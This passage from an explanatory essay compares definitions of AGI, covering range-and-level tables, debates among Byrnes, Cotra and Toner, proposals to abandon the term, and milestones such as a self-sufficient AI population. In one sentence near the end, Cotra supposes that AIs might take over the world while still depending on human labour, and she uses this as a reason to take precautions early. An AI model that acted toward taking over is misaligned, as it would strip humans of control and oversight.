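| Weak AGI | Reasoning, perhaps without long-term memory, perception or continual learning | Human |
| Strong AGI | Everything the average person can do on a computer | Average human |
| Weak superintelligence | Everything any human can do | The best humans |
| Strong superintelligence | The same | Far above the best humans |

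This is clearer than a single threshold, though "strong" means wider in range than "weak" when applied to AGI and higher in level when applied to superintelligence.

One reader replied that a definition of AGI is bad if it *includes* most humans, because the interesting things humanity does depend on abilities that most people lack. The reader also argued that, whatever the word "general" literally means, calling a chatbot AGI because it reasons about as well as an average person would mislead anyone who has read for years that AGI might kill everybody, since they will assume that "AGI" means the thing in those arguments.

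The original writer answered that the famous arguments are mostly about superintelligence, as the title of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* indicates. That is a fair point about the book, but the reader could still be right about the audience, since many people do use "AGI" for a machine that would transform the world. Neither denied that an average person is general in the literal sense. They disagreed about how much capability the term should require and whether its purpose is to describe a system or to warn people about one.

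A third participant thought the trouble came from a failed prediction that any system able to do what chatbots do would also be able to do everything else a person does at a computer. Models could analyse differential equations better than most mathematics graduates but still cite references wrongly. The participant suggested a standard based on the median person after a month of training for the task. This would avoid the odd result that a machine could pass at chess without knowing the rules, because most people don't know them.

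### A new species or a better chatbot?

Steven Byrnes wants to reserve the term "AGI" for something much more powerful. *Artificial General Intelligence*, his short FAQ for a general audience, contrasts future AI that is like today's but better with AI whose arrival is like that of a new intelligent species. Byrnes uses "AGI" only for the second. His example is an AI that, given some money and told to found a company, could do so and run it as well as the best human chief executive working remotely. Millions of copies could do this at once, for ten cents an hour each. Such AIs could also invent new science from scratch and learn to pilot a robot with very little practice.

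Byrnes denies that ChatGPT is AGI in this sense. The FAQ is more than two years old, so it doesn't assess Astra, but nothing in Brockman's or Huang's remarks shows that Astra would qualify. The definition sets a high bar for range, level and autonomy together. One commenter replied that the two pictures differ only in degree, because a language model with more memory, better reasoning and a robot body would gradually come to look like a new species. Byrnes answered that he was writing for people who imagine "ChatGPT but better" as the same world with fewer mistakes. Both could be right, since gradual improvements could still lead to a world that is nothing like the present.

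The policy writer Dean Ball claimed that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI, or at least met OpenAI's definition. Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts the effects of advanced AI, disagreed in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, in January 2026. She argued that the model couldn't do some useful things people do, such as running a vending machine at a profit. She attributed this to a lack of on-the-job learning and flexible long-term memory, which she thought also explained why AI agents could beat human experts at one-off tasks but do worse on long, open-ended projects.

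Later systems have had similar trouble. Huxiu describes an AI that ran a small shop in San Francisco by itself. The AI fell behind on the rent, approved staff leave indiscriminately and lost $62,000 in four months.

But Cotra didn't want to argue for long about the label. She granted that developers had built things that are "pretty general and pretty intelligent", so she and Ball differed mainly about how general and intelligent a system must be to count as AGI. She suspected that many people who think AGI is already here would be astonished by what she expects next, and that the disagreement about what comes next is the one worth discussing.

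### Why vagueness matters more now

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, compares using the word "AGI" to driving to the Bay Area. A driver leaving New York can take the right road knowing only that the destination is "the Bay Area". Near the end of the trip, the roads divide, and the driver has to know whether the destination is San Francisco, Oakland or San Jose.

When machines could only play chess or filter spam, a system that could learn a wider range of tasks would have been progress towards AGI under every definition. Now different definitions imply different research priorities. A developer who wants a machine that learns as flexibly as a person might work on memory, while one who wants to automate most paid work might care more about reliability at routine tasks.

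Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, explains why AI can meet some definitions of AGI years before others. If AI had progressed smoothly from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a person, it would have met all of them at about the same time. Instead, its abilities are uneven, stronger in some areas than in others. She calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud" and thinks today's systems are inside it. One person may use the term for a chatbot with a few tools, another for AI that could run civilisation without people, and a third for a conscious copy of the human brain.

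### Dropping the term

Toner proposes that people stop using the word "AGI". In *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) take a similar position for a different reason. They argue that a goal this contested gives researchers an illusion of consensus and makes it harder to choose good goals. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age.

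Giving up the term "AGI" would mean losing the contrast with narrow AI. Toner agrees that ChatGPT was general in 2022 in a way earlier AI was not. She notes with some irony that people then coined "general-purpose artificial intelligence" to describe it. This suggests that people need a word for breadth and would have to invent another if they gave up "AGI".

Toner suggests "superintelligence" as the replacement term for AI far beyond the present kind. The term is also vague, but what it describes is still far enough away to indicate a direction. It may not last either, since one of her readers had already seen misleading definitions of it appearing, and the US government has since applied the word to AI of every kind.

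### Naming milestones

Toner and Cotra would rather name specific events. Toner lists AI that fully automates AI research, AI as adaptable as humans, AI that no longer needs humans, and AI that is conscious. Each matters for a different reason. Automated research could speed up progress, for example, while adaptable AI could cause permanent job losses.

Cotra's preferred milestone is a *self-sufficient AI population*, meaning AIs and machines that could keep running and copying themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. They would have to repair power stations, mine quartz, manufacture chips and eventually find new raw materials. She thinks AI might reach this milestone within five years and is more likely than not to reach it within ten. A chatbot clearly isn't such a population, and people who disagree about the forecast really do expect different futures.

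But the milestone depends on much besides generality and capability. AIs might have all the necessary abilities and still not be self-sufficient because people hadn't built enough robots. Cotra considers this an advantage, since she expects companies to automate quickly once they can, and anyone who disagrees has a substantive reason. It is a drawback for someone who wants to know how capable a particular model is. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-6 Astra both fall short of self-sufficiency, so the milestone doesn't distinguish between them.

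A milestone can also come too late to serve as a warning. Cotra accepts that AIs might take over the world while still depending on people for physical work, so she doesn't want anyone to wait for self-sufficiency before taking precautions. She also expects a period in which nobody can tell whether the few remaining human workers are still necessary.

### Keeping the term and stating both scales

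The remaining option is to keep using the term "AGI" but always state the range of tasks meant and how well the system does them. Brockman might have said that Astra can attempt nearly any task on a computer, beats almost everyone at research mathematics and fails at most of the office workflows in one test. Walsh and Marcus could then have disputed particular parts of that statement. The forum writer's critic could have accepted it and added that Astra isn't the kind of system to fear most.

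Using two scales keeps the old contrast with narrow AI and allows for weak general systems, which the other two remedies don't name. It still needs an agreed list of domains. The scales also omit some of the disputed points, including whether a system sets its own goals, whether it keeps learning after training, and whether the claim covers the model alone or the model with its harness. Speakers would have to specify these separately, and doing so would not change Maudlin's view.

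The main drawback of a description with a range, a level and three qualifications is its length. Unlike "AGI has arrived", it does not fit in a headline. Reporters and executives would probably shorten it to "AGI", just as people can shorten "Emerging AGI", and their readers would again have to guess what they meant.
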